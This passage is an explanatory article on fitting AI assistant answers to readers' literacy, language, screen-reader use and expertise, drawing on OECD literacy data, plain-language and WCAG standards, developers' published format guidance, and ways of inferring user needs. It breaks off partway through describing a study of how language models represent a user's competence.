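# Fitting an AI assistant's answers to the reader's literacy, language and situation

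## Default answer formats and the people who read them

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests written or spoken in ordinary language. Its answers vary in content and in response structure. Response structure means how long the answer is, what comes first, whether it has headings, lists, tables or bold type, how long its sentences are, and how much it explains. Two answers can give the same facts about a tax deadline and differ in all of these.

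Most people never tell an assistant how to arrange an answer, so it uses its default format, the structure it produces when nothing in the conversation indicates a different one. This default comes partly from training, where the people and models that score answers tend to rate lists and longer answers more highly, and partly from the developer's instructions. Readers with very different skills, languages and equipment therefore get much the same layout. Adaptation means changing the structure or wording to suit a particular reader, channel or situation without making the content less accurate. Shortening an answer by dropping a safety warning does not count as adaptation, even if the result is easier to read.

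### One question and a typical answer

Suppose someone types "How do I get mould off my bathroom wall?" and nothing else. The answer below is invented, but people who have used an assistant will recognise the style.

> #### Removing mould from a bathroom wall
>
> Mould thrives in damp, poorly ventilated rooms. The good news is that you can usually remove small patches yourself.
>
> #### Before you start
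>
> - **Ventilation:** Ensure adequate ventilation before applying any cleaning product.
> - **Protection:** Wear rubber gloves, goggles and a mask.
>
> #### Choosing a cleaner
>
> | Cleaner | Suitable surfaces | Leave for | Notes |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Washing-up liquid and water | Painted walls | No wait | Gentlest option |
> | White vinegar | Painted walls, ceramic tiles | 1 hour | Damages natural stone |
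> | Diluted bleach | Tiles and other non-porous surfaces | 10 minutes | Discolours fabric |
> | Hydrogen peroxide (3%) | Tiles and grout | 10 minutes | May lighten colours |
>
> #### Cleaning steps
>
> 1. **Apply** the cleaner to the affected area.
> 2. **Wait** for the time shown above.
> 3. **Scrub** with a stiff brush, then rinse.
> 4. **Dry** the wall thoroughly.
>
> **Warning:** Never mix bleach with ammonia or vinegar. Both mixtures release toxic gas.
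>
> #### Preventing regrowth
>
> Run the extractor fan after every shower and repair any leaks. For patches larger than about one square metre, consider hiring a professional.

The advice is reasonable, but its arrangement has problems that fluent readers may miss because they skim the whole answer before acting. Someone who reads slowly and acts on each line as it comes will have chosen a cleaner, applied it and scrubbed it off before reaching the warning about toxic gas. Seven separate words are in bold, so the bold type does little to make that warning stand out. The answer also opens with two sentences about mould in general, which the person did not ask for.

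The assistant produces a string of plain characters. In the answer above, each heading is a line that starts with # marks, and each bold word has a pair of asterisks on either side. The app turns these marks, which are part of a system called Markdown, into visible formatting. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) traces Markdown to 2004, when John Gruber released it with help from Aaron Swartz. Gruber borrowed from the way people wrote email, and wanted documents to be comfortable to read even if the marks were never converted. In an app that doesn't convert them, a bulleted list is still fairly easy to read, but a wide table is hard to follow because it is crowded with vertical bars.

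### Who reads the answer

Four groups of readers have reason to want a different layout: people who read with difficulty, people using a second language, screen reader users, and experts. The data on the first group is good, but the data on the other three is poor.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, periodically tests how well adults read. For the latest round, it interviewed about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65, representing 673 million, according to its *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024). The survey scores literacy from 0 to 500 and divides the scale into six levels. The averages below are for the OECD countries and economies that took part and come from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, also by the OECD.

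| Literacy level | Score | Share of adults | What adults at this level can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | Under 176 | 8.9% | Sentences, and usually short, simple paragraphs |
| Level 1 | 176 to under 226 | 17.1% | A single page of up to a few hundred words, if clear cues mark the relevant part |
| Level 2 | 226 to under 276 | 31.4% | Longer texts with some distracting material, simple websites, a two-dimensional table |
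| Level 3 | 276 to under 326 | 30.9% | Dense or lengthy texts, including sources that disagree |
| Level 4 | 326 to under 376 | 10.6% | Long, abstract texts in which distractions are as prominent as the answer |
| Level 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | Probably several dense texts at once (the survey had no tasks this hard) |

On average, about one adult in four reads at Level 1 or below, but the share ranges from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. Even as older generations left the survey, the share rose in half of the countries and economies compared in the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*.

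These descriptions give a rough way to judge the mould answer. The numbered steps are probably fine, because the answer's length is within a Level 1 reader's range and the survey counts following a list, or several sections on one page, as a Level 1 skill. The table of cleaners is harder, since tables with both rows and columns enter the descriptions only at Level 2. Texts with distracting information also enter at Level 2, and a remark about damp rooms is a distraction to somebody who wants to know which bottle to buy. Many Level 1 readers would still cope with the table, because it is small and the levels describe what people can typically do. But the choice of chemical, where a mistake would do the most harm, is in the table, and that is the format weaker readers find hardest.

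Figures for second-language readers are less precise. By rough estimates, more than a billion people speak English as an additional language, compared with somewhat under 400 million native speakers. The first group ranges from hotel staff with a few dozen phrases to professors who publish in English, and the estimate gives little indication of how many of them put questions to an assistant in English. The OECD survey helps only indirectly, because it tests people in the language of the country where they live, so a low score can mean weak reading, weak command of that language, or both. The OECD found that native-born adults with native-born parents scored 44 points higher in literacy than foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents, which is nearly the width of a whole level. Other differences in the make-up of the two groups explain much of that gap, so not all 44 points can be attributed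 to language.

A screen reader is software that reads a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display, and lets the user jump between headings, lists and links. Common estimates are that a little over 40 million people worldwide are blind and a few hundred million more have seriously impaired sight. Neither figure is a count of screen-reader users, because many people with poor sight enlarge the text instead, and some sighted people, including some with dyslexia, prefer to listen. Phones and computers now come with a screen reader installed, which helps users but makes them harder to count.

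Experts are even harder to count, because people are experts only in particular subjects. A building surveyor knows a lot about damp walls but may know nothing about drug interactions. The 12% of adults at literacy Levels 4 and 5 are strong readers, but most of them would still need the mould answer to explain why vinegar damages stone. A surveyor would want that explanation and the advice to wear gloves left out, and would probably want to know what is making the wall wet.

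The groups also overlap. A blind chemist may want a technical answer that is easy to follow when read aloud. A nurse who trained in Manila may read English medical terms with ease but never have seen the word "grout". People with more schooling read better on average, but an assistant that guessed reading skill from schooling would misjudge many people in both directions. According to the OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, 13% of adults with a tertiary qualification, such as a degree, fall short of literacy Level 2. Among those who left before finishing upper secondary school, the figure is 61%, so nearly four in ten reach Level 2 or higher.

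One person's needs also change with the task. Someone choosing between two bottles in a shop may find the table the most useful part of the mould answer. An hour later the same person is on a stepladder in rubber gloves and wants the next step, in large type or read aloud. An assistant that relied on a fixed label such as "low literacy" or "expert" would miss that change.

### Grading readers and grading texts

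Two scales come up constantly in work on adapting answers. One grades people and the other grades texts.

The Common European Framework of Reference, or CEFR, grades a person's command of a language on six levels. The Council of Europe published it in 2001, and language schools and examiners around the world now use it. A1 readers can pick out familiar words and very simple sentences, as on a notice or poster. A2 readers can find predictable information in short everyday texts such as menus and timetables. B1 readers can understand texts in common everyday or work-related language, and B2 readers can understand articles arguing a point of view. C1 readers can understand long, complicated texts, including specialised ones outside their field, and C2 readers can understand practically anything in print. People can be at different levels in different skills, so a question in halting English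 is weak evidence of how well its writer reads.

By these descriptions, the cleaning steps in the mould answer would suit a reader at about B1. Some of those readers would probably not understand "non-porous" and "regrowth", and more would not understand "grout".

The Flesch–Kincaid grade works on the text alone. Researchers developed it for the US Navy in the 1970s, and it expresses difficulty as a grade in the American school system, so that a score of 8 means a text for pupils of about 13 or 14. The formula is

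0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Ensure adequate ventilation before applying any cleaning product" has 8 words and 20 syllables, or 2.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is (0.39 × 8) + (11.8 × 2.5) − 15.59 = 17.0. American students usually finish a first degree at grade 16, so the formula rates this household advice as postgraduate reading.

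"Open a window before you use any cleaner" also has 8 words but only 13 syllables, and the grade drops to 6.7. The whole difference comes from the length of the words. But many bathrooms have no window, and "adequate ventilation" covered those. "Open a window or turn on the fan before you use any cleaner" restores the lost meaning. At 13 words and 18 syllables, it scores 5.8, lower than the version without the fan, because the shorter average word length lowers the grade more than the longer sentence raises it.

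Kincaid's formula suits passages better than single sentences, where one long word can move the score by several grades. It also ignores order and layout, so moving the toxic gas warning to the top of the mould answer would not change the grade. It works badly for second-language readers because it rates words with more syllables as harder. "Ventilation" counts as harder than "grout", although a French speaker already knows "ventilation" from French.

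### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about format

Developers can shape answer formats through training alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also published descriptions of the formats they want, and their preferences have differed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) describes how the company's models should behave. It made Markdown, which includes headings, bold type and tables, the default for anything the assistant wrote, along with LaTeX for mathematical notation. It separately asked the assistant to use formatting "judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". The word "scanning" suggests a reader who looks down the page for the useful part. A person listening to the answer cannot do that, although headings do give a screen-reader user something to jump to.

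Under the same version, a response should start with a direct answer to the question. In its example, a question about the capital of France, "Paris is the capital of France" passes, and a short paragraph on French culture that names Paris only in its third sentence fails. By that standard, the mould answer has a poor opening. The guidance called for thorough, detailed responses but warned against redundant text that wastes the user's time and the developer's money. Answers were to be longer for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and shorter for simple factual questions.

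OpenAI intended nearly all of this as weak guidance. The Spec ranks its instructions, and hints in the context can override the lowest-ranked ones, which it calls guidelines, without the user asking. The Markdown rule and the passage on judicious formatting were both guidelines. The advice on when to answer briefly and when at length ranked one level higher, so only an explicit request could override it. OpenAI set such defaults because, although a model could in theory work out the right style from broader principles each time, doing so would be difficult and would make its behaviour harder for people to predict. The company conceded that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

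A year later, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Spec built around five broad values. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that stronger models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes the same change from OpenAI's own log of edits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and objected that the cuts also affected sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, which Mowshowitz considers matters of character rather than style.

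The new approach is promising for the four groups of readers, since giving everyone Markdown tables would not suit all of them. But it does not settle the format when a reader states no preference, like the person with the mouldy wall, whose nine-word message doesn't mention format. The model must still choose a layout, and will presumably use the one its training has made habitual. So a default still exists, but outsiders have less written guidance to check it against. Changes to the Spec also take time to reach the models. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Finally, people may prefer a layout that does not help them understand.

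Anthropic takes a different approach and sets its format rules in system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and users do not normally see. It publishes the current and past prompts for its Claude apps. Willison (2026) praises this practice but notes that it does not extend to the company's coding tool, Claude Code. In the prompt of 16 April 2026 for the model Claude Opus 4.7 (*System Prompts*), Anthropic firmly rejects the style of the mould answer and tells Claude to use the minimum formatting that keeps a response clear. Claude must write reports, documents and explanations in prose, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the person asks for a list. The one general exception is for material so multifaceted that lists are "essential" to express it. Claude must never use bullets when it declines a request, on the grounds that the extra care softens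 the blow.

These instructions apply only in Anthropic's own apps, not in products that other companies build on Claude through the API, which lets other software call the model. A housing association's repairs chatbot could therefore run on the same model as the Claude app but answer the mould question in a different format.

By September 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its rules on lists. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the list instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 with those for its predecessor, Fable 5. The older prompt allowed lists only on request or where they were essential for clarity, and it banned them from reports and explanations in much the same terms as the Opus 4.7 prompt. The newer prompt drops that ban, along with a rule that every bullet should run to at least a sentence or two, and lets Claude use lists wherever the content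 is complex enough that they "help with clarity". It still calls for minimum formatting, and a new passage rules out formatting in friendly or emotional conversations because it would make them feel formal. Users can overrule much of this. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 directs them to a settings page where they can record their preferences on tone and formatting, which helps those who know the page exists and can say what they need.

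The person with the mouldy wall would therefore get different answers depending on the app and the month. OpenAI's 2025 rules permitted the headings, the bullets and the table if the model judged them useful. Under the April 2026 prompt, Claude should have described all four cleaners in a paragraph unless it decided that a list was essential. The September prompt would easily justify a numbered list of steps. Each default is a guess about who is asking, and may suit some readers better than others. A sighted, fluent reader can work with any of these formats. Someone at literacy Level 1 may do better with the numbered steps than with the table or the paragraph, and a surveyor might prefer two sentences.

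## What plain-language and accessibility standards ask for

People who write leaflets, forms and websites write for readers they cannot see, and standards bodies have turned their experience into rules. The rules from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, cover how to choose, arrange and word the content. Those from W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, cover whether people with disabilities can use the page, including with a screen reader. Both organizations wrote their rules for published pages, so the rules only partly fit chat answers.

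### ISO's four principles

ISO's *Plain language* (2023), or ISO 24495-1, defines a text as being in plain language if its wording, structure and design let the intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Its "readers" include people who skim, listen or read by touch. Experts from 25 countries drafted and approved the standard. Because it has to work in most languages, little of it concerns vocabulary. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* reports that 7% of the standard's roughly 485 ideas are about word choice.

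The first principle is that readers get what they need, which ISO shortens to "relevant". Before drafting, writers should find out how well their readers read, which languages they know, what they know about the subject and what accessibility needs they have. Writers should also identify the readers' purpose, such as carrying out a task, making a decision or understanding a topic, and their context, including their device, available time and emotional state. The document should then include everything these readers need to know and leave out the rest.

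A writer can check a chat answer for relevance by stating the person's purpose in one sentence and seeing which parts serve it. The person with the mouldy bathroom wall wanted to clean it, so the two opening sentences about mould can go. They may not have wanted to choose between the four cleaners in the table, so one recommended cleaner might be enough. The warning about toxic gas has to stay if the answer still mentions bleach.

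The rules for making information easy to find are the easiest to apply to chat. The most important message usually goes first. Steps go in the order people carry them out, and information for most readers goes before information for a few. Where a mistake could cause harm, the warning comes before the instructions. The mould answer breaks this rule. ISO also asks writers to keep related items together and to make items with the same function look alike. The mould answer uses the same bold for labels, verbs and the warning. As a quick check, the first two sentences should contain the answer or an urgent warning, and the headings and bold words, read on their own, should give a fair outline of the rest.

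To make a text understandable, authors should choose familiar words, write clear and concise sentences, keep a respectful tone and make the parts hang together. ISO keeps this advice general and charges for the document. Canada's national standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *CAN-ASC-3.1:2025* (2025), is free and much more specific. Five of its strategies would change the mould answer:

| Strategy | Mould answer | Possible rewrite |
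|---|---|---|
| Use a verb instead of a noun made from it | "Ensure adequate ventilation" | "Open a window or turn on the fan" |
| Use the same word for the same thing | "small patches", "the affected area", "regrowth" | "mould" each time |
| Explain a specialised word where it first appears | "non-porous surfaces" | "non-porous surfaces, which means water cannot soak in" |
| Remove words that add no meaning | "The good news is that" | Nothing |
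| Use "if" for conditions | "For patches larger than about one square metre" | "If the mould covers more than about 1 square metre" |

The Canadian standard also handles long words more sensibly than the Flesch–Kincaid formula. It tells writers to pick the word with the fewest syllables only when readers know the alternatives equally well.

ISO's last principle, that readers can easily use the information, depends on testing. Authors should evaluate a text while they write it, try it with readers, and keep checking after publication. In PLAIN's *eJournal* (2025), Chantale Audet and Amélie Bourret describe turning Canada's new advice on alcohol into a one-page infographic. They held four formal consultations with members of the audience, and many informal ones. Small words such as "only" and "just" greatly affected whether the text sounded neutral, and Audet and Bourret concluded that only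 readers could tell them when they had the tone right. Accessibility Standards Canada goes further in its *Summary of Standard CAN-ASC-3.1:2025* (2025), stating that only members of the intended audience can say whether a text is plain for them.

A developer can test typical answers to common questions with typical readers, but nobody can test an individual chat answer this way before the person sees it. For a single answer, the nearest substitute is to ask whether the person could take the next step without looking anything up. Someone who read the mould answer could probably start cleaning, but might have to look up which surfaces count as non-porous.

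ISO has since extended the series. Part 2, on legal communication, came out in August 2025. Part 3, ISO's *Plain language* (2026), followed in May 2026 and covers writing about science for readers with varied backgrounds, but not papers that specialists write for each other. Part 4 will set requirements for organisations, which matters because Part 1 is only guidance and nobody can be certified against it. *Plain language* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 4 as a draft that was open to public comment until 10 September 2026. Part 5, on document design, was a working draft in March. For digital accessibility, Part 1 refers authors to other standards, including W3C's guidelines and EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard for technology.

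### The WCAG criteria that bear on an answer

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, or WCAG, are a list of testable requirements called success criteria, each assigned level A, AA or AAA. A site that claims level AA, the level laws and contracts usually specify, must meet every A and AA criterion. W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites, because some content cannot meet every AAA criterion. W3C published the current version, 2.2, on 5 October 2023, according to its *What's New in WCAG 2.2*, and ISO has adopted it as an international standard. The planned successor, WCAG 3.0, is still a draft.

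Seven criteria apply directly to a chat answer. The model writes the text and the app turns it into a page, so meeting the criteria depends on both.

| Criterion | Level | What it requires | What the model controls | What the app controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | A | Structure that readers can see is also present in the code or the text | Marking headings, lists and tables as such | Converting the marks into real headings, lists and tables |
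| 2.4.6 Headings and Labels | AA | Headings and labels describe a topic or purpose | Wording of headings in the answer | Labels on buttons and the message box |
| 3.1.2 Language of Parts | AA | The code identifies the language of foreign passages | Very little in Markdown | Adding the language code |
| 4.1.3 Status Messages | AA | Screen readers can announce status messages without moving the user's position | Nothing | All of it |
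| 3.1.3 Unusual Words | AAA | Readers can get definitions of jargon and idioms | Explaining or avoiding them | A glossary, if there is one |
| 3.1.4 Abbreviations | AAA | Readers can get the full form | Writing it out | Little |
| 3.1.5 Reading Level | AAA | Difficult text comes with an easier version or extra help | Writing simply, or adding a summary | A read-aloud button |

A model can fail criterion 1.3.1 with text that looks fine. If it writes "Before you start" in bold on a separate line, a sighted reader sees a heading, but the code contains only bold text, so a screen reader's command for jumping to the next heading skips it. The app can also cause a failure by leaving the model's Markdown unconverted.

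Criterion 3.1.2 matters when an answer mixes languages, as when someone asks for a letter in Spanish with comments in English. Without a language code, a screen reader may read the Spanish aloud with English pronunciation. Markdown has no syntax for marking a language, so the app usually has to detect the change and add the code. The criterion exempts proper names, as well as foreign words that have become part of the surrounding language.

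Criterion 4.1.3 covers messages about results, waiting, progress and errors, such as a notice that the assistant is still working. A blind user who hears nothing after sending a question cannot tell whether the app is busy or has crashed. One W3C technique for chat is to label the conversation history as a log in the page's code, so that a screen reader announces new messages as they arrive.

The reading-level criterion comes closest to addressing the problems of weaker readers. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.5 Reading Level (Level AAA)*, it applies when a text requires more than nine years of schooling to read, not counting names and titles. Instead of rewriting the text, the author can add a simpler summary, a spoken version or explanatory pictures. W3C chose reading level as the measure because its working group found no way to test whether a writer had used the clearest language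 possible.

All three criteria about wording are level AAA. An app can therefore fully meet level AA even if its assistant answers a question about bathroom mould in postgraduate-level English, as long as the headings are coded as headings and the screen reader announces the reply.

### Guidance for people with cognitive disabilities

W3C tries to fill some of this gap with separate guidance on people with cognitive and learning disabilities, such as dementia, dyslexia, attention disorders and intellectual disabilities. A site can conform to WCAG without following this guidance. W3C organises it around users' need to understand what things are, find what they came for, avoid mistakes, stay focused, manage without relying on memory, get help, and adapt the page. The advice on text includes using common words and literal language, keeping blocks of text short, summarising anything long, and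 putting each instruction on its own line.

The point about memory applies strongly to chat. In the mould answer, step 2 tells the reader to wait "for the time shown above", so they have to go back to a table, find the right row and remember a number. Writing "Wait 10 minutes" would avoid this. An assistant makes the same mistake when it refers to "the second option I mentioned earlier".

Easy Read takes simplification further. Its producers write very short sentences with one idea each, usually put a picture beside each idea, and ideally have people with intellectual disabilities check the draft. ISO keeps plain language, for a general audience, distinct from what it calls easy language, for people who have difficulty understanding what they read. The Canadian standard includes some advice close to Easy Read for readers with comprehension difficulties, such as sentences of 7 to 12 words,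 each on a new line. The start of the mould answer might become:

> Mould can look like black marks on a wall.
>
> You can clean off a small patch.
>
> Do not mix bleach with any other cleaner.
>
> This can make a gas that hurts you.

The evidence for Easy Read is weaker than its wide use by health services and charities suggests. Self-advocacy groups have campaigned for it, and many people with intellectual disabilities value having information addressed to them. But reviews have found few controlled studies, mostly small, with mixed results on understanding. Pictures helped in some studies and made no difference in others. Talking the information through with somebody seems to matter a good deal, which a leaflet alone cannot provide. Writers who keep sentences very short may also cut words such as "because" and "so", leaving the reader to work out how two facts connect.

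W3C cites the Open Society Mental Health Initiative's view that no easy-to-read text can suit everyone, because people's abilities differ too much. It is therefore reasonable for an assistant to offer Easy Read or produce it on request, but a few misspelled words are a poor reason to assume someone needs it. A text-only assistant can imitate Easy Read's sentences, but it can't supply the pictures or have readers check the text. Trials of simplified text in general have given clearer results.

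### Which laws make the standards binding

The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, through the national laws of EU member states. It covers a specified set of consumer products and services, including online shops, consumer banking, e-books and phone services, but exempts very small service companies. Businesses commonly rely on EN 301 549 to show they comply. The standard's 2021 edition incorporates WCAG 2.1 up to level AA, including the four A and AA criteria in the table above.

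The Act predates today's chatbots and does not specifically address generated text. A shop's chatbot is part of the shop's sales website, so the accessibility requirements very probably apply to its answers. It is less clear whether they apply to a general assistant's answers, because selling subscriptions online is a covered service but answering questions about mould may not be. The Act also requires information about consumer banking services to be no harder than CEFR level B2. On a natural reading, this covers a bank chatbot's explanation of an overdraft.

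In the United States, a 2024 Justice Department rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 level AA on their websites and apps, including those that contractors run for them. The rule originally gave governments serving 50,000 or more people until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones until 26 April 2027. The department moved in early 2026 to push these dates back, so a city should confirm its current deadline. The rule does not mention chatbots, but its definition of web content is broad enough that a chatbot's answers on a city's website almost certainly count. Title II does not cover private companies' own assistants. Title III covers many businesses but sets no technical standard for websites.

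The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents people need to get benefits, file taxes or comply with federal requirements. Electronic letters, notices and instructions count, so an agency chatbot's instructions arguably do too, but the Act does not settle this. Nobody can sue an agency for breaking the Act. *Plain language certification for organizations* (Slabbert, Bosley and colleagues, 2024) cites reports from practitioners in the United States and South Africa that their plain-language laws are weakly enforced. Such laws can also be repealed, and PLAIN objected to a New Zealand government bill to repeal that country's Plain Language Act.

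Canada's standard *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025) requires the outputs of AI systems to meet the relevant parts of EN 301 549, but it requires plain language only for documentation about the system and for the channels through which people give feedback. A developer could therefore meet the standard with well-coded answers that many people can't understand. The AI standard is voluntary. Canada's plain-language standard is also voluntary unless the government writes it into regulations (Buckie, 2026, *Excitement grows about Canada’s new accessible plain language standard*).

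### A checklist for a chat answer

A reviewer can check an answer against the list below. Most of the rows concern the text, and the last four are for the people who build and test the app.

| Check | Drawn from |
|---|---|
| Does every part serve the person's purpose? | ISO, relevant |
| Is everything the person needs for safety or a decision still there? | ISO, relevant |
| Do the first two sentences give the answer or an urgent warning? | ISO, findable |
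| Does each warning come before the step it applies to? | ISO, findable |
| Are steps in order, with one action each and no need to look back? | ISO, findable; W3C cognitive guidance |
| Does each heading describe what follows, and is it marked as a heading? | WCAG 2.4.6 (AA) and 1.3.1 (A) |
| Will this reader know the words, and does the answer explain the others? | ISO, understandable; WCAG 3.1.3 (AAA) |
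| Does each thing keep the same name throughout? | Canadian plain-language standard |
| Does the answer give the full form of unfamiliar abbreviations? | WCAG 3.1.4 (AAA) |
| Could someone with nine years of schooling follow it, or get an easier version? | WCAG 3.1.5 (AAA) |
| Does the app produce real headings, lists and tables? | WCAG 1.3.1 (A) |
| Does the app identify passages in another language? | WCAG 3.1.2 (AA) |
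| Does a screen reader announce new answers, waiting and errors? | WCAG 4.1.3 (AA) |
| Have people like this reader tried answers like this one? | ISO, usable |

The rows do not deserve equal weight. A missing warning can injure someone, while an unexplained abbreviation usually costs the reader one more question.

### Conflicts between the standards, and gaps

The sharpest disagreement is over reading-level scores. W3C uses reading level as a test, and the Publications Office of the European Union's *Plain language* checklist tells writers to aim for grade 8 or lower. ISO deliberately left readability formulas out because, in its view, what matters is how well readers can use the text. The Canadian government's web style guide still recommended the formulas when ISO made that choice, but its editors later dropped grade levels as a measure of plain language, as Canadian Digital Service's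 *Plain language updates to the Canada.ca Content Style Guide* (2024) explains. A workable compromise is to reread any answer with a high score but never take a low score as proof that an answer is clear.

The standards can conflict over numbers. The Canadian standard recommends words such as "most" or "few" instead of percentages for people with comprehension difficulties. But the ISO standard forbids leaving out what readers need to know, and a patient deciding on an operation may need to know that a complication affects 1 person in 100. An assistant can give both the word and the number: "Few people get this problem. It happens to about 1 person in 100."

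The standards also assume an author who studies an audience, writes one text and tests it before publication, but an assistant writes for one person it may know nothing about, and its answer reaches that person at once. Unlike someone writing a leaflet, it can ask the reader a question or try again when the first explanation fails. The standards give no guidance on when to do either.

The standards also don't cover what should carry over from one answer to the next. ISO's rule that warnings come before instructions applies within a single document. In a chat, a person might read about bleach in the morning and come back in the afternoon to ask whether vinegar works on tiles. Neither ISO nor W3C has a rule on whether the assistant should repeat the warning about mixing them. Repeating it takes one sentence, and the risk here is serious enough to justify doing so.

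## Finding out what a reader needs

An assistant can tell very little about a person from a message such as "How do I get mould off my bathroom wall?" It can learn more in four ways: the person can save a setting, the assistant can ask a question, the assistant can infer the need from the conversation or from its memory of earlier ones, or the app can offer a control that changes the answer afterwards.

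| Way | Cost | Typical error | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved setting | The person must find it and know what to write | It applies where it doesn't fit, or goes out of date | Needs that rarely change, such as "no tables" for someone who listens |
| Question | An extra exchange, which is slow for people who read or type with difficulty | The person can't answer it | The possible answers differ a lot and a wrong guess would be costly |
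| Inference | No effort for the person, but some loss of privacy | A wrong guess that the person can't see | The signals are clear and a mistake would do little harm |
| Control | Someone has to build it, and the model has to write several versions | The versions barely differ, or differ in the wrong way | People know what they need only once they see an answer |

### Saved settings

An app typically adds a user's saved settings to the system prompt, so a blind user who finds tables tiresome to listen to can write "Don't use tables" once and not have to explain it again.

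Most people leave most settings alone, and the people who would gain the most from changing them may find them hardest to use. They have to read the settings page, and to fill in an empty "custom instructions" box they have to describe a style of writing, which even fluent readers find difficult. A few ready-made choices, each with a sample answer, would suit more people than the box.

The model may also stop following the setting. *Pourquoi ChatGPT finit-il (trop) souvent par faire exactement ce que vous lui* (Claessens, 2026) describes a common complaint that ChatGPT stops following requests to keep answers short or never use bulleted lists. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, so an app should enforce a setting in its own code where it can, for instance by turning every table into a list before showing it.

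Settings about layout carry over between subjects better than settings about the reader's knowledge. "No tables" works for both recipes and tax. An electrician may be glad of "Explain everything simply" when asking about a pension, but will be annoyed by it when asking about wiring.

### Questions to the user

Asking people a question is the most direct way to learn something, provided they can answer it. Willison cites an example from Theo Browne's review of OpenAI's Astra 6.2. Browne asked the model for a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*, and after two hours it stopped work with a question about which of two video files one of its own components was writing to. "What reading level would you like?" is also hard to answer, because hardly anybody knows their own reading level.

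Asking readers what kind of answer they want works better than asking them about themselves. "Do you have trouble reading?" can humiliate someone, and the reply may be wrong, because many adults with weak reading skills rate their own reading as good. If the assistant asks "Do you want just the steps, or the reasons too?", the reader can answer in one word without disclosing a reading problem, and the assistant still learns how much to explain.

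The best question is often about the reader's situation. If the assistant asks whether the mould is on tiles or on paint, it can recommend one cleaner instead of listing four in a table, which shortens the answer for a slow reader and a surveyor alike. But each question delays the answer, and the delay is harder on someone who types with one finger, or dictates in a second language, than on a fast typist. So an assistant should rarely ask more than one question, and should usually start by giving whatever part of the answer is safe for everyone.

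### Signals in the conversation

Inference means working out what the person needs from evidence they gave for some other purpose. Some of that evidence is good.

| Signal | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Skip the basics" | Do it, for this topic |
| Words of the question | "Is this efflorescence or mould?" | Use the terms the person used, without defining them |
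| Follow-up showing confusion | "What does non-porous mean?" | Explain that word, and use easier ones from then on |
| Channel | A voice call or a text message | Leave out tables and headings |
| Urgency | "I mixed bleach and vinegar and my eyes are stinging" | Begin with "Leave the room now and get fresh air" |

An explicit request leaves little to infer, though "keep it simple" could mean fewer words or easier ones. The other good signals all bear on the current task and would justify the same response whoever the reader was. For example, anyone with stinging eyes needs instructions in the first line.

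Spelling, dialect, names and occupations are much weaker evidence. Misspellings can come from dyslexia, a second language, a small keyboard or typing in a hurry, and these call for different answers or no change. Dialect suggests where and with whom someone grew up, which has little to do with how well they read. Someone named Nguyen or Kowalski may come from a family that has spoken English for three generations. An occupation is evidence only of what someone knows about that field, so a professional cleaner, for example, probably knows more about bleach than a history professor does.

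Memory of earlier conversations adds more evidence, but some of it is out of date. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment in which researchers changed the facts after an AI agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The experiment was not about answer formats, but a stored note such as "beginner at Python" could easily go out of date in the same way, perhaps within months.

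### How models represent a user's competence

An assistant can also make assumptions about the reader without being asked. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such assumptions inside Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, three fairly small models whose internal workings are open to researchers.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Fuentes and Mueller wrote one set of sentences that sounded expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another that sounded like a novice. They averaged the representations of each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert one. The difference, e, is a direction that runs from "novice" to "expert" inside the model. For any user's message, they then computed an expertise score

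E = h · e / ‖e‖

where h is the model's representation at the end of the message. A higher E means that the model's internal state lies further towards the expert end.

To check that the direction affected the answers, Fuentes and Mueller artificially pushed the models along it. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B wrote harder answers when pushed towards "expert" and easier ones when pushed towards "novice". They measured difficulty as the average of the Flesch–Kincaid grade and the Dale–Chall score, which counts words outside a list that young schoolchildren know.

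For the main test, they took the 20 most common occupations in US labour statistics and had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each. They then added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They varied gender, race, income, age and education, with and without an occupation, and collected 10,000 answers for each group.

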